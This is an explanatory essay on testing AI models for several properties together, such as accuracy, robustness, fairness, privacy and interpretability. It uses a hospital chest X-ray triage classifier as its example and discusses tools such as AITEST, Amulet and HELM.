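# Testing several properties of an AI model at once: why single-purpose tools fall short and what comprehensive testing would require

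## What it means to test a deployed model

*Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), defines testing as any activity that aims to detect differences between the existing and the required behaviour of a machine learning system. Developers test while they build, mostly to choose between versions. Regulators, buyers and outside researchers test later, because somebody has to decide whether the model is good enough to use on real people.

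Most of these models are deep neural networks, programs with millions or billions of numerical settings (weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules such a model follows, so people can't check them by reading the code and have to rely heavily on testing. Most testing software measures one property of a model, such as accuracy, but the decision to deploy depends on several properties and on the software and people around the model.

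Radiologists often read scans in the order they arrive, so a chest X-ray that shows a collapsed lung can sit behind hundreds of routine ones. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a hospital where radiologists reported on 145,063 chest X-rays in twelve months. Suppose a hospital installs a classifier that scores each new scan from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to show something urgent, and moves the scan to the top of the reading list if the score passes a cut-off. A radiologist still reads every scan. Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, reported on a product of this kind that flags suspected lung collapse.

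### The parts of a test

Take the claim "the classifier catches 90% of urgent scans". A test of that claim has five parts, here with invented values:

- The thing tested: version 3 of the classifier, with the cut-off at 0.6. A lower cut-off would flag more scans, so the cut-off belongs in the description.
- The inputs: 2,000 scans from the hospital's own archive.
- The oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct: the majority view of three radiologists.
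- The metric: sensitivity, the share of urgent scans that the classifier flags.
- The threshold for passing: 90%, which the hospital sets before it sees the result.

The oracle is usually the hardest part. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) repeats a division of oracles into four types: rules that testers write, rules that a tool derives from documents and other by-products of development, properties that every program should have, such as not crashing, and human judges. Chest scans need human judges, who are slow and expensive, so testers also use metamorphic relations, which are statements about how two outputs should relate. For example, brightening a scan slightly should not change the flag, and a program can check that without knowing whether the scan is urgent. However, a classifier that never flags anything passes every test of this sort.

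The definition of a test case also depends on the property being tested. Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, faced this problem when they built one tool for several properties. A test case for correctness is one input with its right answer. To check whether a model treats an individual differently because of race or gender, the tester needs a pair of inputs that differ only in that attribute. To compare groups, the tester needs a set of inputs. They therefore defined a test case as a set of samples plus any reference values the check requires.

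Their default threshold for group fairness is unsuitable for some tasks. The metric is disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and the model passes if the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If 6% of older patients' chest scans are urgent and 3% of younger patients' scans are, a classifier that flags exactly the urgent scans has a ratio of 2 between its flag rates and fails. For triage, it makes more sense to compare how many urgent scans the classifier misses in each group.

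### Six properties of the hospital classifier

The hospital would want at least the following. The definitions are adapted from Zhang and colleagues and from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026).

| Property | Definition | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The share of new scans on which the classifier gives the right answer | Radiologists' labels |
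| Stability under noise | How well accuracy holds up when images change for ordinary reasons, such as blur or a worn sensor | The labels of the original scans |
| Resistance to manipulation | How hard it is for someone who alters a scan on purpose to change the classifier's answer | The labels of the original scans |
| Equal performance across patient groups (fairness) | The absence of unjustified differences in error rates between groups | Labels, plus a record of each patient's group |
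| Privacy of training records | How little anyone can learn from the classifier about a patient whose scan helped to train it | The list of patients in the training data |
| Explanations a doctor can use (interpretability) | How well a doctor can understand why the classifier flagged a scan | Doctors who try to use the explanation |

Some of these properties have exact definitions. Zhang and colleagues define accuracy, which they call correctness, as E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], the probability that the model's answer h(x) equals the true answer c(x) when x comes from the distribution of future data. Testers don't have future data, so they estimate E(h) by the share of right answers on a sample.

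Robustness is then the drop in correctness after some disturbance. The term covers both stability under noise and resistance to manipulation, which require different tests. A noise test adds random grain to many scans and measures the average drop in accuracy, whereas resistance to manipulation depends on the worst case. A classifier is locally robust at a scan x if no altered scan within a fixed distance of x gets a different answer, so one bad pattern of pixels is enough to break local robustness. A classifier could lose almost no accuracy under random grain and still fail on a pattern that an attacker searched for. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude more generally that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to the others.

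For privacy, the usual formal standard is differential privacy. Let D₁ and D₂ be two training sets that differ in one patient's record, and let A be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

With a small ε, the trained model would be almost the same with or without that patient's data, so it can reveal little about the patient. The formula doesn't measure whether any diagnosis is right. Fairness has many competing formulas, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues found no consensus on which one to use. They also found no mathematical definition of interpretability.

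### Model and system

A model is the trained component of a system, which also includes the model's instructions, data sources, filters, tools, interface and users. Srivastava (2026) writes that "a deployment decision is a decision about a system, not about a model" in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test evidence to such decisions.

The best illustration is a trial much like the hospital example. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospital groups in England. The software moved suspicious X-rays up the reading list only on randomly chosen days, but the people reading them could see its markings every day. Reordering cut the median time from X-ray to report from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan, the next step in finding lung cancer, was 53 days with and without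 reordering. Time to diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the reports did not speed up enough to matter, perhaps because the hospitals had little capacity to read X-rays immediately and arrange follow-up.

No one could have predicted this from the classifier's accuracy, because the bottleneck was elsewhere in the hospital. The trial shows that using the software to reorder the list did not help patients reach a CT scan or a diagnosis sooner. It does not show that the software is useless, since both arms had it.

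The same gap exists for language models, which developers wrap in instructions, search tools and filters. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) asks researchers to state the level at which they collected their evidence and to limit their claims to it. But according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), testing a system with access to any and all tools can make the results harder to interpret, because a good score may reflect the tools more than the model. The paper still predicts that isolating the core model will become increasingly impractical, partly because companies often do not disclose how their systems work internally.

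### Benchmark score and assessment

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. An assessment is a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the assumptions needed to get from a score to an assessment. Even using a score to estimate the expected error on new data of the same kind normally requires three assumptions: the model's developers did not use the test data, the test data are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. If a hospital tests a model on archived X-rays and then buys a new X-ray machine, the new scans may no longer match the archive, in which case the score is no longer a good guide to the model's error on them. Conclusions that go beyond expected error on similar data need further assumptions.

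One figure from the English trial is easy to misread in this way. Woznitza and colleagues calculated the software's specificity only on scans where it and the radiology report had disagreed about some finding. For opacities (whitish areas on the scan), the specificity was 0.40, meaning that the software correctly left unmarked only 40% of the scans without one. This figure is correct for those scans, but it leaves out the 65,065 scans on which the software and the report agreed, so it is not the software's overall specificity.

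A score also leaves out whatever the scoring rule ignores. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes this problem in office tasks, where a grader may check that a script runs but not what state it leaves the system in. For the hospital, a sensitivity of 92% provides no evidence about privacy.

### White-box and black-box access

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes) and the gradients, which show how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. Grey-box access falls between the two. A separate category, outside-the-box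 access, covers documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

A hospital that sends scans to a vendor's cloud service and gets flags back has black-box access. If the hospital has labelled scans, this is enough to measure accuracy, stability under noise and differences between patient groups. It is much less useful for testing resistance to manipulation. The hospital can try attacks that work by repeated queries, or borrow attacks built against other models, but it cannot use the model's gradients to find the most damaging change, so a pass rules out less. To test privacy directly, by checking whether an attacker can tell whose scans trained the model, the tester has to know whose scans were used, and only outside-the-box access provides that list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders who test the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box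 access, at the developer's discretion.

### The argument for joint testing

With these terms in place, the case for testing several properties together runs as follows.

1. Acceptable deployment depends on several properties.
2. Most tools measure one property, or a few.
3. The results of separate tools cannot simply be joined.
4. Properties interact: a change that improves one can raise or lower another.
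5. A system's behaviour does not follow from its model's scores.

Therefore, testers must test the properties jointly, on the system as configured.

If only premises (1) and (2) were true, the hospital could buy six tools and put the reports together. Premises (3) and (4) rule this out, and a sceptic should question them most. Premise (5) supports only the last clause, so someone could reject it and still want joint tests of the bare model.

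Premise (1) seems obvious, but one could reasonably object that accuracy is all that matters and that the other properties are just accuracy measured more carefully. For example, a classifier that fails on blurred scans or on scans of elderly patients is inaccurate on those scans.

The objection is partly right about noise and patient groups, because both are measured by accuracy on particular slices of the data. But the overall average does not show these separate figures. Suppose nine in ten urgent scans come from patients under 80, and the classifier catches 95% of those but only 60% of the urgent scans from older patients. Its overall sensitivity is 91.5%, so it passes the 90% threshold despite its poor performance on older patients.

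*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of a hidden slice. The study tested six models, all trained on images paired with text, on scans of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. All six did worse when the image showed no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. This suggests that the models had partly learned to spot the tube. Patients without a drain include those who have not yet been treated, the people an urgent flag is meant to help.

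The objection applies less well to manipulation, privacy and explanations. An attacker picks the inputs, so accuracy on ordinary scans is weak evidence of what the attacker can achieve. In *AI-Compass*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) warn that someone could make invisible changes to a scan so that a benign tumour registers as malignant and misleads the doctor, though they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. Privacy can fail even when every answer is right. If the classifier is noticeably more confident on scans from its training set, an outsider can use that to guess whose scans were in it. The radiologist still has to search the whole image if the classifier flags a scan correctly but gives no usable explanation.

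Premise (1) is also true in a legal sense, because a hospital cannot acceptably deploy a system it may not lawfully use. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices remain classified as high-risk, and the duties that apply from August 2, 2028 also cover data governance, transparency and human oversight. The US rule for radiology triage software, section 892.2080 in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), already requires manufacturers to provide stand-alone performance results, evidence of effective triage and enough cases to estimate performance separately for each important patient subgroup. That section does not require tests for manipulation or for the privacy of training data.

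So the list of properties varies by place and by use. By the US definition, triage software does not mark a location in the image. *AT-CXR* (2025), an experimental triage system, produces maps that highlight suspicious regions, and a product that used such maps to direct doctors to a spot would fall outside the category. Triage software also never removes a scan from the queue, so a missed flag is less harmful than a missed diagnosis. A hospital could reasonably accept less detailed explanations and lower sensitivity from such a tool than from one that reads scans on its own. Premise (1) still holds, because it is only that several properties matter and doesn't specify which ones or how much.

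Zhang and colleagues grant that the properties are "not strictly independent" in their root causes, but hold that they show up as different behaviours and "deserve being treated independently" in testing. Anyone who argues for joint testing has to explain why treating them independently is wrong.

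## Why tools for single properties do not combine

Two surveys support premise (2), that most tools measure one property or a few. Both were written by people with a competing tool to present, which is a reason to check what each survey counted.

Zhu and colleagues compared AI-Compass with seven earlier tools: DeepXplore, DeepGauge, DeepTest, DeepMutation, DeepMutation++, NeuronFair and InterpretDL. The seven columns in their table cover basic metrics, mutation (small deliberate changes to a model or its inputs), neuron analysis, white-box attacks, black-box attacks, interpretability and support for several kinds of model. Only AI-Compass has all seven, as expected, because the columns list its own features. The table has no column for privacy or fairness, and the paper discusses NeuronFair, a fairness tool, under interpretability. The paper also mentions three popular attack libraries (ART,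 Foolbox and TextAttack) but leaves them out of the table.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) reviews 11 libraries before presenting its own. Seven cover a fair part of one kind of risk, and none has modules for security, privacy and fairness together. Some were not designed to cover all three. Opacus, for example, is software for training models with differential privacy. Zhu and colleagues present ART as a robustness tool, while Waheed and colleagues note that it also includes some privacy attacks.

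Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) had no testing tool to promote, so their evidence is more independent. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, they catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners. They did not count how many properties each tool covers, but some interviewees complained that templates and checklists focused too narrowly on fairness. One government auditor wanted a resource that also covered explainability, privacy and transparency, and said that for now "we have to... find open source tools and put them together ourselves".

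Premise (2) is true of most tools but not all. AITEST, a tool by Aggarwal and colleagues, already tested correctness, fairness and robustness in 2021, but it appears in neither competitor's survey.

Premise (3) is harder to establish because it requires explaining why a hospital with good tools for robustness, fairness and privacy can't just collect the three reports.

### Access and attackers

The most efficient attacks on an image classifier use its gradients to repeatedly shift every pixel a little in the direction that raises the classifier's error. A tester who can only send scans to an API, the interface through which one program queries another, cannot use these attacks because they don't have access to the gradients.

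A fairness tool needs only outputs, labels and patient groups, but a direct privacy test needs the list of patients in the training data. A tester with white-box access could have every weight and still lack that list, since *Frontier AI Auditing* treats outside-the-box access as separate from the other levels. The three tools may therefore need three different agreements with the vendor.

*Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021) added an attack to AITEST that only queries the model, so testers can use it without access to gradients. The program adds a pattern of noise to an image, keeping it faint by limiting the change to any pixel. It then records the model's answer, updates a statistical estimate of which patterns do the most damage, and uses the estimate to choose the next pattern. The attack cut one model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.8% to 10%,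 and another's on small colour photographs from 92.1% to 9%. These images are only about 30 pixels wide, and a chest scan has far more pixels to search, so the program could miss a weakness there.

Combining results is also difficult because the two kinds of access reach different objects. An API gives access to the network plus whatever the vendor has put around it, such as image resizing, filters and a cut-off. Casper and colleagues count this as a weakness of black-box testing because the tester cannot study the filters separately from the rest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as a strength because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Both points are fair, and together they imply that a gradient attack on the bare weights and a fairness test through the API test different things.

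Security and privacy tests also depend on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In a robustness test, the attacker changes a scan before it reaches the classifier. In a membership inference test, the usual test of privacy, the attacker has a patient's scan and, without changing it, tries to find out whether it was in the training data. A low success rate for one of these attackers is no evidence of how well the other would do.

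Waheed and colleagues say that differences in datasets, threat models and implementations make a combined library hard to build, and their own baseline results illustrate this. They tested most risks on networks of one family, with test accuracy of about 91%. A well-trained model leaked too little for the membership attack to work, so they ran that test on a deliberately overfit network of another type, which scored 94% on its training data and 77% on new data. This is a reasonable way to check that the attack code works, but it means the robustness and privacy figures in their results table describe different models, even though one tool produced both.

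### Labels and metamorphic tests

The tools also use different criteria for a correct output. An accuracy tool needs radiologists' labels, while many robustness tools use metamorphic relations instead. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and explains that it is economical because a tester can define a relation once and use it as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests.

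Formally, a relation on two inputs is an implication,

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the model. If x₂ is a slightly brighter copy of the scan x₁, then f(x₂) should equal f(x₁). The test fails when the left side is true and the right side is false. The correct answer for x₁ appears nowhere in the formula, so a model that makes the same mistake on both scans passes.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often this matters. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three older language models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2). They used labelled datasets so they could compare the two oracles. The figures below are rounded shares of all tests.

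| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metamorphic test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Metamorphic test failed | 11% | 10% |

Metamorphic tests and labels each catch faults that the other misses. When the original answer was wrong, the metamorphic test still passed about 73% of the time (27 out of 37). This figure is probably somewhat too high, because one of the four tasks allowed several right answers and the labels accepted only one. Conversely, 11% of tests failed although the original answer was correct. In many of these cases, the model answered the altered input incorrectly, which a label for the original could not reveal.

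Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so a different answer from the model was weak evidence of a fault.

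Image tests have the same weakness. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier changes its answer. These programs assume that the correct label stays the same. The researchers asked 220 people to look at the results. For photographs of house numbers, people recognised most of the images as digits, but on average only 38% of the recognisable ones kept their original label. One program produced convincing house numbers that showed a different digit, so the classifier was often right to change its answer. The programs did better on a large set of everyday photographs, where at least 83% of recognisable images kept their labels.

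The edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line on a chest scan, and enough blur would remove it. No radiologist could then tell from the image that the scan was urgent, but a robustness tool that counts every changed flag as a failure would still penalise the classifier for no longer flagging it. So 90% accuracy and a 90% pass rate on blurred scans are not comparable, because accuracy depends on radiologists' judgments and the pass rate depends on someone's assumption about how much blur is harmless.

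### Model judges

Many tools for language models use a third kind of oracle, another language model that acts as a judge and marks the answers. A hospital adding software that drafts radiology reports might want one, because radiologists could not read thousands of test drafts. But the judge also makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how these distort the score.

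Let θ be the true share of correct answers. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and q₀ its specificity, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then, on average,

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)·θ + (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that is always wrong scores 30%, one that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's errors raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, so the gap between two models looks smaller than it is.

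If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

To estimate the error rates, people mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. This step, called calibration, requires some of the human labelling that the judge was meant to replace. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with these error rates and a raw score of 30%, the tester needs about 200 human-marked answers to narrow the uncertainty about θ to a range of ten percentage points.

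A judge's calibration on one model's answers can be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests the effect of reusing a calibration across models. The correction divides by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator above, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it marked answers from Gemma 3. When J is this small, a small error in the calibration becomes a large error in the result. In the paper's case study, a shared calibration made the more accurate of two models look worse, with apparent confidence.

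Fiedler compared models rather than properties, but there is no reason to expect a judge to be equally reliable when it checks whether a draft report is accurate and when it checks whether the draft reveals who the patient is. Even if two tools used the same judge, each would need its own calibration, and a new one whenever the model changed.

### Units, data types and frameworks

A correctness test uses one input, while a group fairness test uses a whole set, so totals across properties can mislead. Suppose the hospital classifier passes 1,840 of 2,000 correctness tests and fails the single test that compares older and younger patients. The pooled pass rate is 1,840 out of 2,001, which still rounds to 92%. The failed test barely changes the total, even though it may be the most important result.

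Differential privacy, defined earlier, has yet another unit, because it is a property of the training procedure rather than of any answer the finished model gives. Two procedures could produce identical classifiers even if only one of them satisfies the definition.

The type of data limits which tools a tester can use, because images, text and tables each need their own way to measure how far apart two inputs are. For example, a tester can limit a change to 1% of a pixel's brightness but can't change a word by 1%. The same property can also require unrelated tests for different types of data. In the version of AITEST that Haldar and colleagues describe, an image classifier is robust if it keeps its answer under fog, rotation and similar changes, while the robustness test for speech recognition counts the words that the software gets wrong when there is restaurant noise in the background.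 Their interpretability test works only on tables, so the hospital could not use it on its scans. The test builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the columns, and checks that the tree is short and usually gives the same answers as the model.

Tools also depend on software frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and run models. Amulet, for example, takes PyTorch models. Because their five programs needed different frameworks, Riccio and Tonella rebuilt TensorFlow models in PyTorch with the same weights.

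Converting a model between frameworks usually works, but not always. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found almost no difference after conversion to ONNX, a common exchange format, but larger errors after conversion to Apple's CoreML format. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes a network that labeled an image 0 in TensorFlow but 8 after conversion to Microsoft's CNTK, because tiny differences in arithmetic had grown from layer to layer.

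Of the 54 developers surveyed in *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), 37 converted models for deployment, and only about a third reported verifying the conversion by testing. If the vendor converts the classifier for its cloud service, a robustness result for the original file probably still holds, but someone has to check that it does for the converted model.

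### Model versions

Even if two tools accept the same model through the same API, they may test different versions of it if they run a month apart, because a deployed language model can change while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists such changes, including further training, quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) and new built-in instructions.

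*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often this happens. For more than four months, the study sent short hourly requests to 189 language model endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights. The study could not confirm all 37. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly.

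This evidence is about language models, and a medical device maker may well control its releases more tightly. But Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees reported the more general problem that companies often leave out or only partly disclose details of model versions. Without those details, an auditor can't tell whether two reports describe the same model.

### Three reports on one classifier

Suppose the hospital runs three separate tools on its X-ray classifier. The values are invented, but a sensible person might make each choice.

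| | Robustness tool | Fairness tool | Privacy tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | The vendor, who has the weights | The hospital, through the API | The vendor, who has the training list |
| Model | Version 3 | Version 3.1, released since | A copy of version 3, retrained on half of the training scans |
| Scans | 500 from a public collection | 2,000 from the hospital's archive | The training scans, half of them left out of the copy |
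| Cut-off | 0.5, the tool's default | 0.6, as in use | None, because the tool uses raw scores |
| Result | Accuracy falls from 93% to 88% under small deliberate changes | Sensitivity is 92% under age 80 and 89% above | An attacker identifies 0.2% of training patients, with 0.1% false alarms |

Each result may be correct, and each looks acceptable. Only the fairness result describes the classifier that the hospital uses.

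The difference in cut-off alone can make the vendor's robustness result too favourable. To hide an urgent scan with a score of 0.65, an attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.15 at the vendor's cut-off of 0.5, but only by slightly more than 0.05 at the hospital's cut-off of 0.6. The same attack would therefore hide some urgent scans in the hospital that it failed to hide in the vendor's test.

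The privacy tool uses a different model because measuring success requires scans that were in the training data and similar scans that were not, and the easiest way to get both is to retrain on half of the scans. But a classifier trained on half as many patients may memorise each of them more or less than the real one does.

The reports also leave questions that involve two properties unanswered. The robustness tool had no age data, so it could not test whether the deliberate changes hide older patients' scans more often than younger patients'. The reports do not show whether the patients whom the attacker can identify are mostly from one group, which is a realistic worry. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of privacy and fairness in chest X-ray models, cites earlier findings that vulnerability to membership inference differs between groups. It also cites evidence that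 a fairness gap at one site does not necessarily carry over to another, so the hospital cannot assume that its own fairness result holds for the public scans. The two earlier studies closest to its analysis of how X-ray models encode demographic information did not measure privacy.

Someone could object that these problems are just carelessness, since the hospital could require every test to use version 3.1, a cut-off of 0.6 and its own 2,000 scans. Recording a version number takes no special software. Sourget and colleagues, for instance, checked the same six X-ray models for both fairness and reliance on chest drains.

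The objection is right about versions, cut-offs and frameworks, but not about some of the other differences, which come from the properties themselves. A valid accuracy test needs scans that the classifier has never seen, whereas a membership test must include scans from its training data, so the same set of scans cannot be used for both. Similarly, a test that compares two groups cannot be run on a single scan, whatever toolmakers agree on.

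Even matched tests lose information if the tools report only totals. Suppose the classifier is right on 92% of the 2,000 scans and keeps its answer under noise on 90% of the same scans. The share on which it is both right and stable could be between 82% and 90%. It is 82% if the mistakes and the unstable answers fall on entirely different scans, and 90% if every mistake is also unstable. With results for each scan, the hospital could calculate the exact share. If the two totals come from different scans, this range is not guaranteed.

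So premise (3) holds, but its support for the conclusion is limited. Separate reports cannot simply be joined, but part of the remedy is ordinary record-keeping: a fixed model, fixed settings and results for every input. The hospital can do this without replacing its separate tools with a single one.

### The case for specialist tools

Tools probably became specialised because each property had its own data, attackers and measure of success. A researcher who wanted a better privacy attack had no need for a fairness metric. Specialisation also helps because people who work on one kind of failure can search for it much harder.

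The clearest evidence comes from privacy research. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences that earlier evaluations had judged effective. They started from LiRA, a strong membership attack. To find out if a patient's scan was in the training data, the attacker trains many imitation models, some with the scan and some without, and records how confident each group is on that scan. The attacker then checks which group the real model more closely resembles in its confidence. In one experiment, Aerni and colleagues trained 64 imitation models.

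They then adapted the attack to each defence, as a real attacker would, and measured leakage for the most exposed records instead of averaging over all records. Under this test, the five defences leaked about ten times as much as the earlier evaluations had suggested. None did as well as a carefully tuned version of a standard method that adds noise during training.

An average measure of privacy can miss a complete failure for one person. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence that protects everyone except one person, whose presence in the training data it reveals. In a dataset of 50,000 records, that person has no privacy, but an attacker gains almost nothing on average, so the defence passes the usual tests.

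A broad tool that used a standard attack and reported an average score could easily have given all five defences a passing result. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured breadth over depth in Amulet. It includes LiRA, but someone with expertise in privacy still has to adapt the attack to each defence.

The mismatches above also matter least when a specialist tool finds a failure. If a privacy specialist shows that an outsider can identify patients from the deployed classifier, the hospital has a reason to stop using it, whatever scans the fairness tool used. The mismatches do the most harm when every report is favourable, because the hospital then has to assume that all the good results are true of one classifier at the same time.

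## Tools that put several tests in one place

Producing several test results with one program is the most direct way to make them all describe the same classifier. Researchers have built such programs since at least 2021, but the programs differ in how much their tests share. AITEST runs its tests through one pipeline, HELM also uses the same inputs for them, and AI-Compass puts their results in a single chart that compares models.

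### AITEST and its pipeline

To use AITEST, a tester supplies the address of the model's API, templates for its inputs and outputs, and the training data, then picks properties from a list. A separate program for each property generates test cases, and the framework sends them to the model and stores the answers. Because Aggarwal and colleagues defined a test case as a set of samples plus reference values, the framework can process correctness and group fairness tests the same way. Each test case passes or fails, and a metric is any formula computed over the cases and their results. If the vendor replaces the model behind the API, the tester can run the stored cases again on the new version, which removes one of the mismatches in the hospital's three reports.

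The number of properties a tester can check depends on the type of data. The table below covers the original tool together with the extension Haldar and colleagues described later in 2021.

| Data | What AITEST checks |
| --- | --- |
| Tables | Correctness, fairness to groups, fairness to individuals, robustness, interpretability |
| Text | Whether the label survives typos, noise, paraphrase and changes of adjective, tense or voice |
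| Time series | Whether the forecast error reacts as it should when someone shifts or reorders the data |
| Images | Whether the label survives eleven fixed changes, such as fog and rotation, and one attack |
| Speech | Word errors under background noise, and with a different accent or gender of speaker |

For its X-ray classifier, the hospital would get only the robustness tests.

For tables, AITEST builds a decision tree that imitates the model, then generates an equal number of artificial rows for each path through the tree, so unusual cases get as much testing as common ones. On models trained with public data, the generated rows reached 50% more paths than random data. Compared with held-out data, they exposed failures of individual fairness on about 16% more paths and failures of robustness on about 45% more.

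The tester can also ask for rows from a different population, such as one with more elderly patients. Results on these rows differed from those on held-out data by 15% to 194%, depending on the property. A robustness or fairness score therefore depends on the population as well as the model.

Aggarwal and colleagues also report that the text tests found problems in all six client models they tried, and that retraining on the failed cases made the models more accurate and more robust. This is encouraging, but the paper omits the details because of client confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were or whether the retrained models improved on anything besides the kinds of tests they had failed.

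Haldar and colleagues tested interpretability on three public datasets. The imitation tree agreed with the model on 91% to 98% of samples, and its longest path had 12 to 18 questions. The user sets the thresholds and so decides whether a chain of 18 questions counts as interpretable.

AITEST tests each property in a separate run, and each run generates its own cases. Because the results for a model come from different sets of inputs, a tester still can't calculate the share of cases on which the model is both right and stable. The hospital could not calculate this share from its separate totals either.

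### HELM and its grid

HELM, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), comes much closer to solving this problem. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) sets up a grid of scenarios and metrics. A scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. The seven metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. With 16 core scenarios, the grid has 112 cells, and the paper reports results for 98 of them (87.5%).

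HELM measures robustness by altering the questions in each scenario, for example by adding typos, and taking the worst result for each question, so a model gets credit only if it answers every altered version correctly. The resulting score is close to the share of cases on which a model is both right and stable. HELM can calculate it because it tests accuracy and robustness on the same questions.

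HELM's best-known coverage figures measure how much of its own list of core scenarios models had been tested on, not how much of their behaviour anyone had examined. Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of these scenarios, even counting tests run under any conditions. HELM raised this to 96.0% for 30 models, all tested in the same way. The scenarios were all in English, and the grid had no column for privacy or interpretability, though HELM included 26 further scenarios on narrower topics such as memorised text.

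Filling the grid took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. The commercial APIs cost $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 GPU hours.

HELM gave every model the same style of prompt, because details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. This is sensible for comparing models, and the paper states that it evaluates "the language model, not a scenario-specific system". A hospital that writes its own prompts could get results anywhere in a range like that, so it could learn only a little about its own setup from a model's high rank in HELM.

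About a year later, the project dropped much of the grid. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" and introduced a smaller benchmark that covered only capabilities. It left out the altered questions because the simple robustness and fairness metrics had correlated well with accuracy. Calibration was dropped because many newer models' APIs no longer provided probabilities.

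The second reason is hard to dispute, since nobody can measure calibration in this way without the probabilities. The first is weaker. A model can score well on worst-case accuracy only if it is accurate to begin with, so some of the correlation is built into the metric. A correlation across 30 models also doesn't rule out exceptions, and the original paper reports a large one. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the questions were altered. A robustness column is meant to show such drops, which someone who looked only at accuracy would miss.

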